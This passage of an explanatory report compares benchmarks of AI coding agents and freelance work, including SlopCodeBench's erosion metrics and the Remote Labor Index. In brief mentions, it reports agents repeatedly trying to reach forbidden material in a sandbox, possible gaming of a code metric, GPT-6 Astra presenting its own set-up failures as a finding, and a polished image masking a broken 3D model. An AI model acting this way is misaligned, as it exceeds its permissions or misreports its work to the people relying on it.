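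To avoid rejecting good patches, FrontierCode has an AI model adjust the tests to the names and wording each agent chose. Its authors also had to write a second valid solution that differed from their first and confirm that the grader accepted it.

### How much is a matter of taste

One objection is that a low acceptance rate may reflect the reviewers more than the code. In the human baseline, maintainers refused 32% of patches that their own projects had once merged, so part of any refusal depends on who reviews the patch and when.

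METR's adjustment corrects for maintainers' inconsistency only if they were as inconsistent about AI patches as about human ones. METR also asked them to rate how close each patch was to being acceptable, from 0 to 100%. About 85% of the human patches were rated at least 80%, so the maintainers mostly agreed that these were nearly finished and differed over the last details. With 80% as the pass mark, the models' results were still only about half their test scores. Maintainers also refused some patches because they broke other code or did not solve the problem, which are not matters of taste.

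The objection is stronger against AI judges, which can reward a style for its own sake, as the experiments with bold text showed. Ehrenberg says that Snorkel AI tested its judges against human experts and that the panel gives more consistent scores than a single judge did. The panel is Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, made by two of the companies in the ranking. Using both reduces the risk of bias towards one maker's models, but the two may share other biases.

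Scores also depend on which requirements a benchmark treats as essential. Another maintainer might have merged Opus 4.8's patch despite how it printed long warnings, and asked for a small correction afterwards. If the task's author had treated that requirement as less important, the same patch could have earned most of the points instead of none. Scores on FrontierCode and Senior SWE-bench are therefore better for comparing models than for estimating how much of an agent's work a particular project would accept.

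Maintainers' preferences still matter because maintainers decide what gets merged. Many of these preferences are also useful, since tidy code is easier to change later. In 2025, METR considered whether documentation and readability would matter less once agents did most of the maintenance, but thought this somewhat unlikely because both become more useful as a project grows.

### Progress on work that is hard to score

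Developers can train a model on tests automatically by rewarding it whenever its code passes. Documentation and good design have no equally simple check, so models' abilities in these areas may lag behind. METR raised this possibility in 2025, but it had also seen agents make decent progress towards such goals and thought these abilities might be improving about as fast as the ability to pass tests, from a lower starting point.

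METR provides newer evidence in its latest report on public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Its main measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model in the 2025 study, had a horizon of about one hour. The best public models now reach up to 27 hours, on newer and harder tasks with checkable answers, and the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. Kinniment and colleagues found that models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score.

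For one of those tasks, models designed new tests of AI ability and METR's researchers graded the designs. A year ago the models were "clearly below the bar", while recent ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar", according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. But METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, so a design could presumably meet the bar without being useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

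Neither task involves a maintainer or a pull request, so they are indirect evidence about code review. The tasteful solve rates are more direct evidence, and they rose from 30.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 39.3% for Opus 5.5 within a few months. That is progress, though slower than one might expect from the time horizons. Matt Putz, who worked on METR's report, expects that trends on hard-to-score work will remain difficult to establish. Every measurement of such work needs people to judge the results, and the maintainers' reviews showed that people do not always agree even about work they have already accepted.

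## Code that must be extended by the agent that wrote it

Maintainers who refuse an untidy patch often expect it to make later changes harder. Nobody can check that prediction by using the software. Suppose the imagined theatre has one hall, and one agent builds a booking site that records a ticket as "seat 14", while another builds a site that records it as "main hall, seat 14". Both sites sell the same tickets and pass the same tests. When the theatre opens a studio with its own seat 14, the site that records the hall needs one new entry in a list. The other site needs changes to its database and to every page that mentions a seat.

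Someone reading the code would notice this difference only if they guessed that a new hall was coming. If the theatre had started selling tickets in another currency instead, recording the hall would not have helped. Preparing for every possible change is wasteful, since most never happen. How hard a program is to change depends on what people later ask for as well as on the code, so the most direct way to measure it is to make some changes. In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) had agents build small programs and then extend them several times.

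### A search tool in five stages

In one of the benchmark's problems, code_search, the agent builds a command-line tool that searches source code. The agent sees the requirements for only one stage at a time.

| Stage | New requirement | Work for an agent whose tool handles only Python text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find exact text or text patterns in Python files | None |
| 2 | Search JavaScript and C++ files too | Recognise more file types and apply each rule to the right languages |
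| 3 | Find code by its structure | Add a way to analyse the structure of each language |
| 4 | Select particular kinds of code and fix matches automatically | Extend that analysis and keep fixes from colliding |
| 5 | Add Go, Rust and Java | Repeat all the language-specific work three times |

For stage 1, an agent can write a loop that searches every Python file for some text. Stage 2 is still easy, because text search works the same way in any language. At stage 3, a rule such as `$X == $X` must find every place where a program compares any expression with itself. Text search can't do this reliably, because the expression may be long and contain its own brackets. The usual solution is to parse each file into a tree, which takes a different parser for each language. Adding Go, Rust and Java is then fairly easy if the agent has kept its language-specific code in one place. Otherwise, it must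 find and extend every piece of that code throughout the program.

The post that introduced an early version of the benchmark, *slop code bench*, describes 21 runs with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.2. Almost every run passed the first two stages of code_search, and none passed a later one. A demo after stage 2 would have shown the tool searching three languages correctly. Across the three problems in this test, results also varied more between runs as the work went on. The standard deviation of the share of tests passed, divided by the mean share, rose from 0.12 at the first stage to 0.31 at the last.

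Stage 3 would be hard even for an agent starting from an empty folder, so these failures do not prove that the early code caused them.

### What the agent inherits

SlopCodeBench has 36 problems, each divided into three to eight stages called checkpoints, for a total of 196. The specifications describe only the commands or web requests that the program accepts and the output it returns. The agent chooses the files, functions and overall structure. At each checkpoint, it starts a new session with the new specification and its own code, but without the earlier conversation. Nobody replaces its code with a better solution between checkpoints, so a poor early choice remains until the agent changes it.

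The tests are hidden, and the agent never learns whether it passed. Chapados, Gagné and Dziri (2026) ran other models on the same benchmark for *Metrics-in-the-Loop*. The agents tried many times to reach forbidden material, and the operating system blocked every attempt.

Core tests cover behaviour that the specification states or shows in an example. Other new tests cover the rest of the checkpoint's functions and its handling of errors. Regression tests are all the tests from earlier checkpoints, run again to check that old features still work. Orlanski and colleagues report three solve rates:

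| Solve rate | A checkpoint counts as solved if the program passes |
|---|---|
| Core | The core tests for that checkpoint |
| Isolated | All the new tests for that checkpoint |
| Strict | All the new tests and all the regression tests |

If an agent adds JavaScript search perfectly but breaks an error message from stage 1, stage 2 counts towards the core and isolated rates but not the strict rate.

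### Erosion and verbosity

A program can also become harder to change while passing every test. Orlanski and colleagues track two signs of this in the code itself. Erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. The calculation starts from cyclomatic complexity, which is the number of points where a function can take one of two paths, plus one. Each function then gets a "mass":

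mass = complexity × √(lines of code)

erosion = mass of functions with complexity above 10 / mass of all functions

Suppose a program has one 100-line function with a complexity of 25, and five 25-line functions with a complexity of 4 each. The large function has a mass of 25 × 10 = 250, and each small one has a mass of 4 × 5 = 20. The total mass is 350, so erosion is 250/350, or 0.71.

An agent can lower this figure without simplifying the program. A complexity of 25 means 24 branching points. If the agent split the large function into three with eight branching points each, every function would have a complexity below 10 and erosion would be zero. The program would still have as many branches, although three short functions with clear names may be easier to read than one long one.

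Verbosity is the share of lines that are wasteful or duplicated:

verbosity = lines flagged as wasteful or duplicated / all lines

Verbosity is the share of a program's lines that are wasteful or duplicated. A line that is both counts once. Software finds wasteful lines by searching for 137 patterns, such as needless checks. If a 1,000-line program has 200 wasteful lines and 150 duplicated ones, and 50 lines are both, its verbosity is 0.30.

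Claude Opus 4.7 produced a clear case of erosion in a problem called forge, a command-line tool for managing computing resources. The tool's main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, and its complexity rose from 13 to 92. The first version used Python's standard tool for reading command-line options. By the end, Opus had replaced it with its own code, which had a separate pair of nearly identical branches for each of seven options.

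### How agents compared with human projects

None of the 15 models in the original study solved any problem from beginning to end. GPT-5.5 had the highest strict rate, at 14.8% (29 of 196 checkpoints), and Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest core rate, at 67.3%. Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' attempts at a problem, and verbosity rose in 75.5%. The average number of highly complex functions in a program grew from 3.6 to 23.7.

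Orlanski and colleagues also measured 473 public Python projects, using up to 30 commits from the history of each.

| | Human projects | Agents' programs |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Average verbosity | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| Share in which erosion rose | 53% | 77% |
| Typical rise in erosion per step | 0.005 | 0.026 |

The last row is the weakest comparison, because a human step is the interval between two sampled commits, while an agent's step is a new set of requirements. The averages are a sounder comparison, and the human averages vary little with a project's popularity. However, the agents wrote small programs, and their instructions mentioned only satisfying the specification. Human programmers might also have cut corners under those instructions, but the study did not give them the same problems.

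High verbosity can also be deliberate. Transformers, a widely used machine-learning library, scores 0.451, slightly above the agents' average, because its maintainers keep separate files for each type of model even where the code repeats.

Better instructions produced cleaner code. Orlanski and colleagues tried a prompt that listed bad habits to avoid and another that told the agent to plan first and tidy up afterwards. The results for GPT-5.5 were:

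| Instructions | Erosion | Verbosity | Strict rate | Core rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solve the specification | 0.49 | 0.32 | 14.8% | 66.8% |
| Avoid the listed habits | 0.21 | 0.21 | 9.2% | 63.3% |
| Plan first, tidy afterwards | 0.29 | 0.25 | 8.2% | 67.3% |

With the list of habits, GPT-5.5's code was less eroded than the average human project. But the prompts mainly improved the starting point, and the code usually kept deteriorating at about the same rate. Only GPT-5.4 with the list of habits had better code at the end than at the start. Across three models, the strict rate fell by an average of 2.4 points with the list and 3.6 points with the planning prompt. Each combination had only one reported run, so some of that may be chance.

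### Results for newer models

The leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* page had the following results in November 2026. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 are there for comparison.

| Model and effort setting | Strict | Isolated | Core | Erosion | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, high | 9.2% | 17.3% | 57.7% | 0.70 | $2.53 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 14.8% | 28.1% | 66.8% | 0.49 | $1.51 |
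| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 14.3% | 32.1% | 70.9% | 0.66 | $3.84 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 14.3% | 29.6% | 74.0% | 0.70 | $0.99 |
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 16.3% | 31.6% | 69.4% | 0.56 | $3.87 |

GPT-6 Astra has the best strict rate, but it leads GPT-5.5 by only three checkpoints out of 196, which could easily be chance. Progress is clearer between the two Claude models. At less than half the cost, Opus 5.5 strictly solved 28 checkpoints, compared with 18 for Opus 4.5, and passed the core tests on 145, compared with 113, but its code was just as eroded. Astra's code is still more eroded than the average human project, but its verbosity, 0.158, is below the human average.

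### Why core rates are so much higher

An agent can pass most of the tests yet solve very few checkpoints. In the early runs on code_search, GPT-5.2 at high effort passed an average of 82% of the tests, but no run got past stage 2. The four newer models that Chapados and colleagues tested passed between 67% and 78% of the tests at the final checkpoint.

Small failure rates compound over many tests, as they do over the steps of a long task. If failures were independent, an agent that passes each test 98% of the time would pass all of ten core tests 82% of the time, but all of 100 tests only 13% of the time. Raising the pass rate per test to 99% would raise the chance of passing all 100 to 37%. Strict rates have risen much more slowly than that, which suggests that many of the remaining failures involve details that one model after another gets wrong.

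The strict rate is also low because a single early mistake can make the agent fail every later checkpoint. The regression tests keep checking the broken feature, and since the agent gets no test results, it will fix the mistake only by chance. The isolated rate excludes regression tests, and on that measure Astra's score nearly doubles, from 16.3% to 31.6%. But Astra still failed at least one new test on 134 of the 196 checkpoints. Some of those failures may also come from earlier mistakes, because new features often depend on old ones.

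In half of the problems, GPT-5.5 did not strictly solve any checkpoint, so it failed even the first version, which it wrote from scratch. The 14.8% figure includes these failures and therefore understates how well GPT-5.5 extends its own code.

Another possible cause is unfair tests. Orlanski and colleagues expect agents to work out some edge cases that the specification does not mention. At stage 3 of code_search, for instance, only an example shows how to order several matches. Real customers leave things out too, but a programmer can ask them. At least one other member of the team reviewed each problem and its tests. An outside review would still be worthwhile, given OpenAI's estimate that 30% of SWE-bench Pro is broken.

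Unstated requirements cannot explain all the failures. Core tests cover only what the specification states or shows, and the average core rate across the models in the original study still fell from 64.6% at the first checkpoint to 35.5% at the last.

### Whether the inherited code is to blame

That fall may have happened because the agents' own code was hard to extend, or because the later checkpoints were harder. In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separated these two causes by giving agents the same task twice. The agent started once from code with the human developers' earlier changes and once from code with its own.

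They built 100 sequences of three tasks from the histories of 50 Python projects, and tested five agent programs with two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash. The figures below show the share of second and third tasks after which the new feature worked and all earlier tests still passed.

| Agent's own earlier code | Tasks | Success from developers' code | Success from agent's own code |
|---|---|---|---|
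| All cases | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% |
| Already failed earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| Passed all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% |

The agents scored 14 points lower overall when building on their own work, but only because that work often contained faults. When their code had passed all the earlier tests, they did about as well as when they started from the developers' code, but they almost never repaired code that had failed any. Part of the drop to 1.9% follows from the definition, since an inherited failure also counts against the next task. But the agents were also 7.6 points less likely to get the new feature itself working.

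In one case, Claude Code had to add a function that reads a list of code changes from text. It split the text into lines in a way that dropped the line endings, so its code failed the hidden tests. The next task was to let another part of the program accept text. The agent succeeded when it started from the developers' code, but when it started from its own, it found its faulty method, used it again and failed.

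Regressions also slowed Carlini's agents late in their work on the C compiler, until automatic checks stopped them from breaking old features. Pan and colleagues likewise recommend running the tests from earlier tasks after every change. Their agents could not do this because those tests were hidden, but the owner of a real project would normally let an agent run them. The 14-point loss is therefore probably larger than it would be in a project with good tests.

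The study provides less evidence about programs that agents write entirely by themselves. The developers' changes had a median length of 17 lines, in projects with a median of 1,744, so the agents were working mostly within a structure that people had designed.

### Whether erosion predicts trouble

Evidence from SlopCodeBench suggests that erosion matters less to agents than its name implies. Orlanski and colleagues compared several measurements of the code at one checkpoint with the results at the next.

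| Measurement | Correlation with next pass rate | Correlation with next cost |
|---|---|---|
| Erosion | −0.02 | 0.17 |
| Complexity of the most complex function | −0.12 | 0.36 |
| Lines of code | −0.21 | 0.50 |

Erosion was almost unrelated to whether the agent passed the next tests and only weakly related to what the work cost. Program length predicted both better. Length may not be the cause, though, because programs are longest at the late checkpoints, where the requirements may also be hardest.

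Chapados and colleagues tested the effect of erosion more directly by removing it. After each turn in which an agent changed its code, a tool listed the changed functions with a complexity above 6 and prompted the agent to simplify them. A comparison group got the same general advice about clean code at the same points but no complexity measurements. The table gives results for 35 of the SlopCodeBench problems.

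| Model | Erosion with general advice | Further reduction with measurements | Change in share of tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.430 | 0.428 | +1.9 points |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.530 | 0.529 | −1.4 points |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.046 | 0.045 | +1.5 points |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.696 | 0.692 | 0.0 points |

The measurements removed nearly all the erosion and kept it at or below 0.022 at every checkpoint. The prompts in the original study had not done this, so the decay is avoidable after all. But the share of tests passed did not change by a statistically significant amount, even at the final checkpoint, so the cleaner programs showed no measurable improvement in how well they worked.

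Much of the improvement came from splitting functions. When Chapados and colleagues repeated the calculation, counting every function used in only one place as part of the function that called it, only 8% to 18% of the reduction remained for three of the models. The agents did more than game the number, though. The same three models' programs also had 14% to 21% fewer branches. The researchers read 20 of the largest reductions from two models and judged that 17 had divided the code into parts with a clear purpose that could be tested separately.

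Messy code may still make an agent less efficient. In *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, Trivedi and Schmitt (2026) prepared a cleaner and a messier version of six projects, with the same behaviour. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, attempted 33 tasks ten times on each version. It passed practically the same share of hidden tests on both, 91.3% on the cleaner code and 92.1% on the messier code. On the cleaner code it used 7% to 8% fewer tokens and returned 34% less often to files it had already edited. However, on 11 of the 27 main tasks it read more tokens when the code was cleaner. Trivedi and Schmitt both work for SonarSource, which sells tools for finding untidy code, so they had no commercial reason to want to find that tidiness made no difference to correctness.

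All these experiments involve a single change or a short series of changes. Chapados and colleagues expect clean structure to matter more as agents extend programs of millions of lines, and they call for a benchmark with long sequences of changes. Their expectation is plausible, but their results do not yet support it. The experiments also leave out the people who maintain the code. An agent that can reread a 240-line function with 92 paths in seconds may find it manageable, but a maintainer who has to approve a change to it may reasonably find it too complex.

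### Rewriting instead of extending

An agent could discard a badly designed program and write a new one whenever the requirements change. Price would not be an obstacle for problems of this size, since running GPT-5.5 on an average problem cost about $8, including all checkpoints.

The agents mostly did not do this. The lines they changed at a checkpoint fell from 97.4% of the program early in a problem to 29.5% late in it, partly because the programs had grown. Yet the average cost per checkpoint more than doubled between the first and the last.

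A rewrite would have been risky under the benchmark's rules. Each new session includes only the latest specification, so the agent would have to work out earlier requirements from its old code and any notes it had left. It could easily copy an old mistake, as Claude Code did with the line endings, or drop a feature whose purpose was unclear. A rewrite would be safer for the theatre if it had kept every earlier request and a test for each one, because an agent could then rebuild the site for two halls and check that refunds, discounts and seat changes still worked. None of these studies tested this approach, so it is unknown whether rewriting the code would work better than patching it again.

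## Freelance projects judged as a paying client would

Automated tests can settle many questions about a program, but not whether an animation or a floor plan is worth paying for. For *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), researchers at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, which sells data to AI developers, therefore collected 240 finished freelance projects and had people judge whether AI could do them as well. The benchmark covers 23 kinds of work, including video, 3D modelling, graphic design, architecture, games and data analysis. Most projects came from freelancers on the online market Upwork, who sold the researchers copies of work they had already done.

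Each project consists of a brief, the files needed for the job, and a professional's finished work. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent receives the brief and the files, and has to deliver everything without asking questions.

### How evaluators decide

An evaluator opens the professional's work and the agent's, and decides whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version. To pass, it must also meet the brief at least as well as the professional's. Three evaluators judge each submission and the majority decides. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass:

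automation rate = (projects passed / all projects) × 100

In October 2025, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six projects out of 240. GPT-5 reached 1.7%.

The evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but agreement would be high even by chance when almost everything fails. Two evaluators who each accepted 3% of submissions at random would agree about 94% of the time (0.97² + 0.03² = 0.942). Mazeika and colleagues also ran more informative checks. They re-examined every accepted submission to remove false positives, and two of the researchers judged a sample of 50 submissions again, looking for wrongly rejected work, and found none. A sample of 50 can't exclude an error rate of up to 5.8%, so the true automation rate could have been as high as about 8%, but not 30%.

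### What was wrong with the early submissions

Mazeika and colleagues sorted the reasons that evaluators gave in about 400 evaluations.

| Problem | Share of submissions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% | Childlike drawings made of basic shapes |
| Incomplete or malformed work | 35.7% | An eight-second video instead of eight minutes |
| Technical faults | 17.6% | Corrupt or empty files |
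| Inconsistencies | 14.8% | A house that looks different in each view |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one submission can have several problems. Scale AI describes an agent that had to change the cut of the diamond in a picture of a client's ring. The agent ignored the picture and submitted two new, amateurish images of rings that did not match each other.

Most of these faults are easy to see. An evaluator can reject an eight-second video without inspecting it closely, and evaluators took only 11.4 minutes on average to reach a verdict. Much of the work in 2025 wasn't polished, so misleading polish was not the main problem.

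The Washington Post (2026) published several submissions, including two projects where a client who only glanced at the AI's work might have paid for it. One was a digital version of a hand-drawn floor plan. The best AI system's plan looked plausible but was completely wrong. The other was an interactive dashboard of data from the World Happiness Report. The AI versions looked adequate at first glance, but some countries had no data, text overlapped, and the legends had the wrong colours or none.

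All-or-nothing scoring can also make an agent look worse than it is. In another project the newspaper describes, the best AI-made web game was playable but lacked the brewing theme the client had requested. Under the scoring rule, that game counts the same as an empty file.

### The rise to 15.8%

By early 2026 the best score was still only 4.2%, from Claude Opus 4.6. Three newer models did better in July: GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and Claude Fable 5 scored 16.1%, according to Clark's *Import AI 464* (2026). Fable 5's score covered only 218 projects because the US government restricted access to the model before evaluators could finish, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. If Fable 5 had failed all the remaining projects, it would still have scored 14.6%. The current version of the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant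 Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives its score as 15.8%, which is also the top score on Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard. The leaderboard has no entries for Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra.

With 240 projects, the margins of error are roughly 1% to 5% for Manus and 12% to 21% for Fable 5, so the improvement is real. The five-project difference between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 could easily be due to chance.

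The models also had much better scaffolding, meaning the program and tools that surround a model and let it act as an agent.

| | October 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit per project | One hour by default in one of the set-ups | 24 hours |
| Spending limit per project | $30 | $50, or $150 for Fable 5 |
| Software | A general desktop or command line, plus image, speech and video generators for some agents | A desktop with over 30 professional applications |
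| Review before delivery | At most, instructions to check its own work | A second agent criticises the work and the first revises it |

The Center for AI Safety reports that the critic improved results, because agents tend to be too optimistic about their own work. But it has not published results for the new models in the old set-up, so the contribution of the scaffolding is unknown. Comparing the two Claude models gives a rough indication. Both ran in the same agent program with the same tools, and Fable 5 scored 7.5 points higher, which is more than half of the 13.3-point rise since October. Most of that 7.5-point gap presumably comes from the model, although Fable 5 also had a larger budget to cover its higher prices. The other 5.8 points reflect some mixture of better models and better scaffolding. The scaffolding may have contributed more than this suggests, since Fable 5 might have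 done far worse without professional software.

### An AI judge that accepted too much

The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human evaluators with an AI judge that opened both versions in real applications. It adjusted the judge until the judge accepted about 3% of the work of four earlier models, roughly the share people had accepted. The judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's submissions and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, more than twice as many as people did. At least 65% of the GPT-5.5 submissions it accepted must therefore have been false positives. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order.

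One client wanted a bathroom redesigned, with a 3D model and realistic pictures of it. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture, but had made it with an image generator. Its 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures. An evaluator could discover this only by opening the model in 3D software, which current AI judges don't do reliably.

Between the earlier models and these two, the share of work that the AI judge accepted rose about sixfold, while the share that people accepted roughly doubled. This would make sense if the work's appearance had improved faster than its quality. A client who relies on a quick look, or on an AI reviewer that can't operate the software, is therefore more likely to accept bad work from a new model than from an old one.

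### GDPval and its much higher scores

OpenAI's benchmark *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) came out at about the same time as the Remote Labor Index, and its results look very different. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, based on their own work in 44 occupations, such as law, nursing and finance. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared AI work with a professional's without being told which was which. They took over an hour per comparison, far longer than the evaluators of freelance projects.

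Experts rated Claude Opus 4.1's work as good as the professional's or better in 47.6% of cases. GPT-5, which completed 1.7% of the freelance projects, had a win rate of 39%.

Task length is a weak explanation. GDPval's tasks are shorter, with a median of five hours, and models did best on those under two hours. But when the Center for AI Safety grouped the freelance projects by how long they had taken a professional, the newer models did no worse on the long ones. They still couldn't do some work that is quick for a professional, such as transcribing music, but they finished in minutes some coding and digital art that would have taken a person hours.

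The type of work probably matters most. A typical GDPval task requires a single file, often a document, spreadsheet or slide deck. The bathroom project requires more than 25, including pictures of three designs, six furniture layouts, and plans for lighting and electrical outlets. The Remote Labor Index also excludes content writing, partly because AI could already do much of it. AI's successes on the index in 2025 were mostly in audio, images, reports and simple data displays, so a benchmark with more of that work would have produced a higher score.

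Both benchmarks supply all the context an agent needs, so context explains little of the gap between their scores. But it matters when applying those scores to ordinary work. When Patwardhan and colleagues shortened the GDPval requests to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse.

The two benchmarks also use different standards. GDPval's experts compared unlabelled work, so the professional's version could lose. In the Remote Labor Index, the professional's version is acceptable by definition, and evaluators know which version is the AI's and have been trained in common AI faults. Mazeika and colleagues give no score for a second freelancer doing the same jobs, but it would probably be below 100%, just as maintainers refused some human patches that their own projects had once merged. Still, a corrupt file would be unacceptable under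 any standard, so the difference in standards can't explain most of the gap.

### What the experts noticed about formatting

Opus 4.1 had the best overall result in GDPval because its work looked better, with stronger document formatting and slide layout. GPT-5 was more accurate, including in calculations and following instructions. Experts therefore still preferred the better-looking work overall, even after spending more than an hour on each comparison. Their preference may be reasonable, since a client could justifiably refuse a report with unreadable slides, and GPT-5 did better than Opus on text-only tasks. But someone who needs correct figures above all could choose the wrong model from the overall score.

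GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors. Black squares appeared in more than half of its PDFs, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had serious formatting faults. Patwardhan and colleagues then told it to convert its files to images and check them before delivery. That one instruction eliminated the black squares, which could have led someone to dismiss GPT-5's analysis. It also cut the share of faulty PowerPoint files to 64% and raised GPT-5's win rate by five points.

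GPT-5's work was often usable even when it lost a comparison. Other experts reviewed a sample of these losses and rated roughly half as usable but weaker than the professional's version. They preferred GPT-5's version in 23% of cases and rated about 29% of the losses as bad or worse, including 3% as potentially catastrophic.

### Nearly ready or far from ready

The same two models can look very different depending on the test. Mercor, which sells data and evaluations to AI developers, reports scores for the original GDPval tasks and for its own extended version.

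| Model | Original GDPval | Mercor's extended version | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% | 15.8% |

Fable 5 leads Opus 4.8 in every column except the first. Someone who saw only that column would think that Opus 4.8 was the better model and that both had overtaken most professionals. The original tasks have been public since 2025, so the models' training data may include them. Mercor's tasks may also be harder, but that alone would not obviously reverse the models' order.

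Models look even better when the standard is lower. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues at MIT, 2026) draws on over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of AI performance on more than 6,000 text-based tasks. The work had to be minimally sufficient but did not have to match a professional's. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, models succeeded roughly 60% of the time in spring 2024 and over 70% by autumn 2025. The paper projects success rates of 88% to 97% on most text-based tasks by 2030 if the trend continues. In autumn 2025, the best agent on the Remote Labor Index failed 39 projects out of 40. Both results can be right because the MIT tasks are shorter, involve only text, and have a lower pass mark.

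The same work can look good or bad depending on how it is judged. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave newer models some of the regular work of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the requirements Epoch sets for its own staff, yet Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing so little room to answer that 22% of the runs produced nothing, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A reader would have had to check the set-up to notice the mistake.

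The right standard for a client depends partly on the cost of checking. Suppose a professional tries an AI once, reviews the result, and does the job from scratch if it isn't good enough. Patwardhan and colleagues calculate the expected time as follows:

expected time = AI's time + review time + (1 − w) × time to do the job

Here w is the chance that the AI's work is good enough, which was 39% for GPT-5. The average GDPval task took a professional 404 minutes, while GPT-5 took about four and reviewing its work took 109. The total with GPT-5 is therefore about 360 minutes, 11% less than the professional alone. GPT-5 alone was 90 times faster than the professional, so reviewing and redoing its work used up nearly all of the gain.

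At Fable 5's success rate of 15.8%, the same review time would make the job about 12% slower than not using AI. But evaluators of the freelance projects needed only 11.4 minutes to review work that had taken an average of 28.9 hours. If a client could check that quickly, trying Fable 5 first would save about 15% of the time. However, the evaluators had a professional's finished version to compare against, which a real client would not have. The saving would also be lost if the client missed a fault in a floor plan and someone built from it.

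### Early demos as forecasts

People who saw early demos as a sign of what was coming can point to a sixfold rise in less than a year. Scale AI wrote in October 2025 that the data did not support fears of imminent, widespread automation. That was fair given the results at the time, but anyone who treated 2.5% as a lasting limit was badly wrong.

An agent can have a low pass rate even when its work is close to acceptable, because small failures compound over a project as they do over a long task. If a project has 25 parts that must all be good enough, and failures are independent, a pass rate of 2.5% means that each part succeeds 86% of the time, and a pass rate of 15.8% means that each succeeds 93% of the time. An agent that got most parts right would already have made an impressive demo in October 2025, and a modest improvement in each part would have produced the whole rise from 2.5% to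 15.8%. On the same assumptions, a 50% pass rate requires each part to succeed 97% of the time, and a 90% pass rate requires 99.6%.

The childlike drawings and corrupt files show that many early failures were nowhere near acceptable, so this calculation fits only some of the projects. Mazeika and colleagues found better evidence that unfinished work can reveal progress when they had evaluators judge which of two agents had come closer to satisfying the client, even if both had failed. Newer models generally ranked higher, although every automation rate was below 3%. But these comparisons used randomly chosen projects, whereas a presenter chooses what goes into a demo.

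Other evidence for the trend was weaker than it sounded. In January 2026, Jason Hausenloy, one of the researchers, told The Washington Post that "the trend lines are there", after Google's newest model had scored 1.3% and its predecessor 0.8%. Hausenloy was right about the direction, but a difference of one project, three instead of two, could not have established it.

The rise also does not mean that early demos showed work ready for clients. A client who hired Manus in October 2025 for projects like these would have received unacceptable work 39 times out of 40. As late as July 2026, the Center for AI Safety judged that none of the three Fable 5 submissions it displayed would pass as finished work. One was a new version of the ring, which at first looked much better than earlier attempts, but a closer look revealed crude prongs around the stone.

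One success also doesn't establish that demos are generally good forecasts. Self-driving cars had convincing demos decades before anyone could rely on them. Measuring how often a demo leads to a dependable product would require counting the demos that didn't, and the Remote Labor Index has no record of those. Demos also give little indication of when a dependable product will arrive. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, completed half as many projects as Manus, which had done most of its work in June.

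A more useful forecast names a particular task, a standard and a date. For Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (February 2026), researcher Anson Ho had Claude Code rebuild an interactive website for an economic model. The result looked "pretty cool" and worked as a website, but many of its economic predictions were far from the original's. Ho gave AI a 10% chance of building a version good enough to use by the end of 2026, and a 50% chance by late 2027. By October, Epoch had partly automated the simpler job of making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on the first try. But when Epoch asked the same model for a graphic in Epoch's house style, it produced one too cluttered to use.
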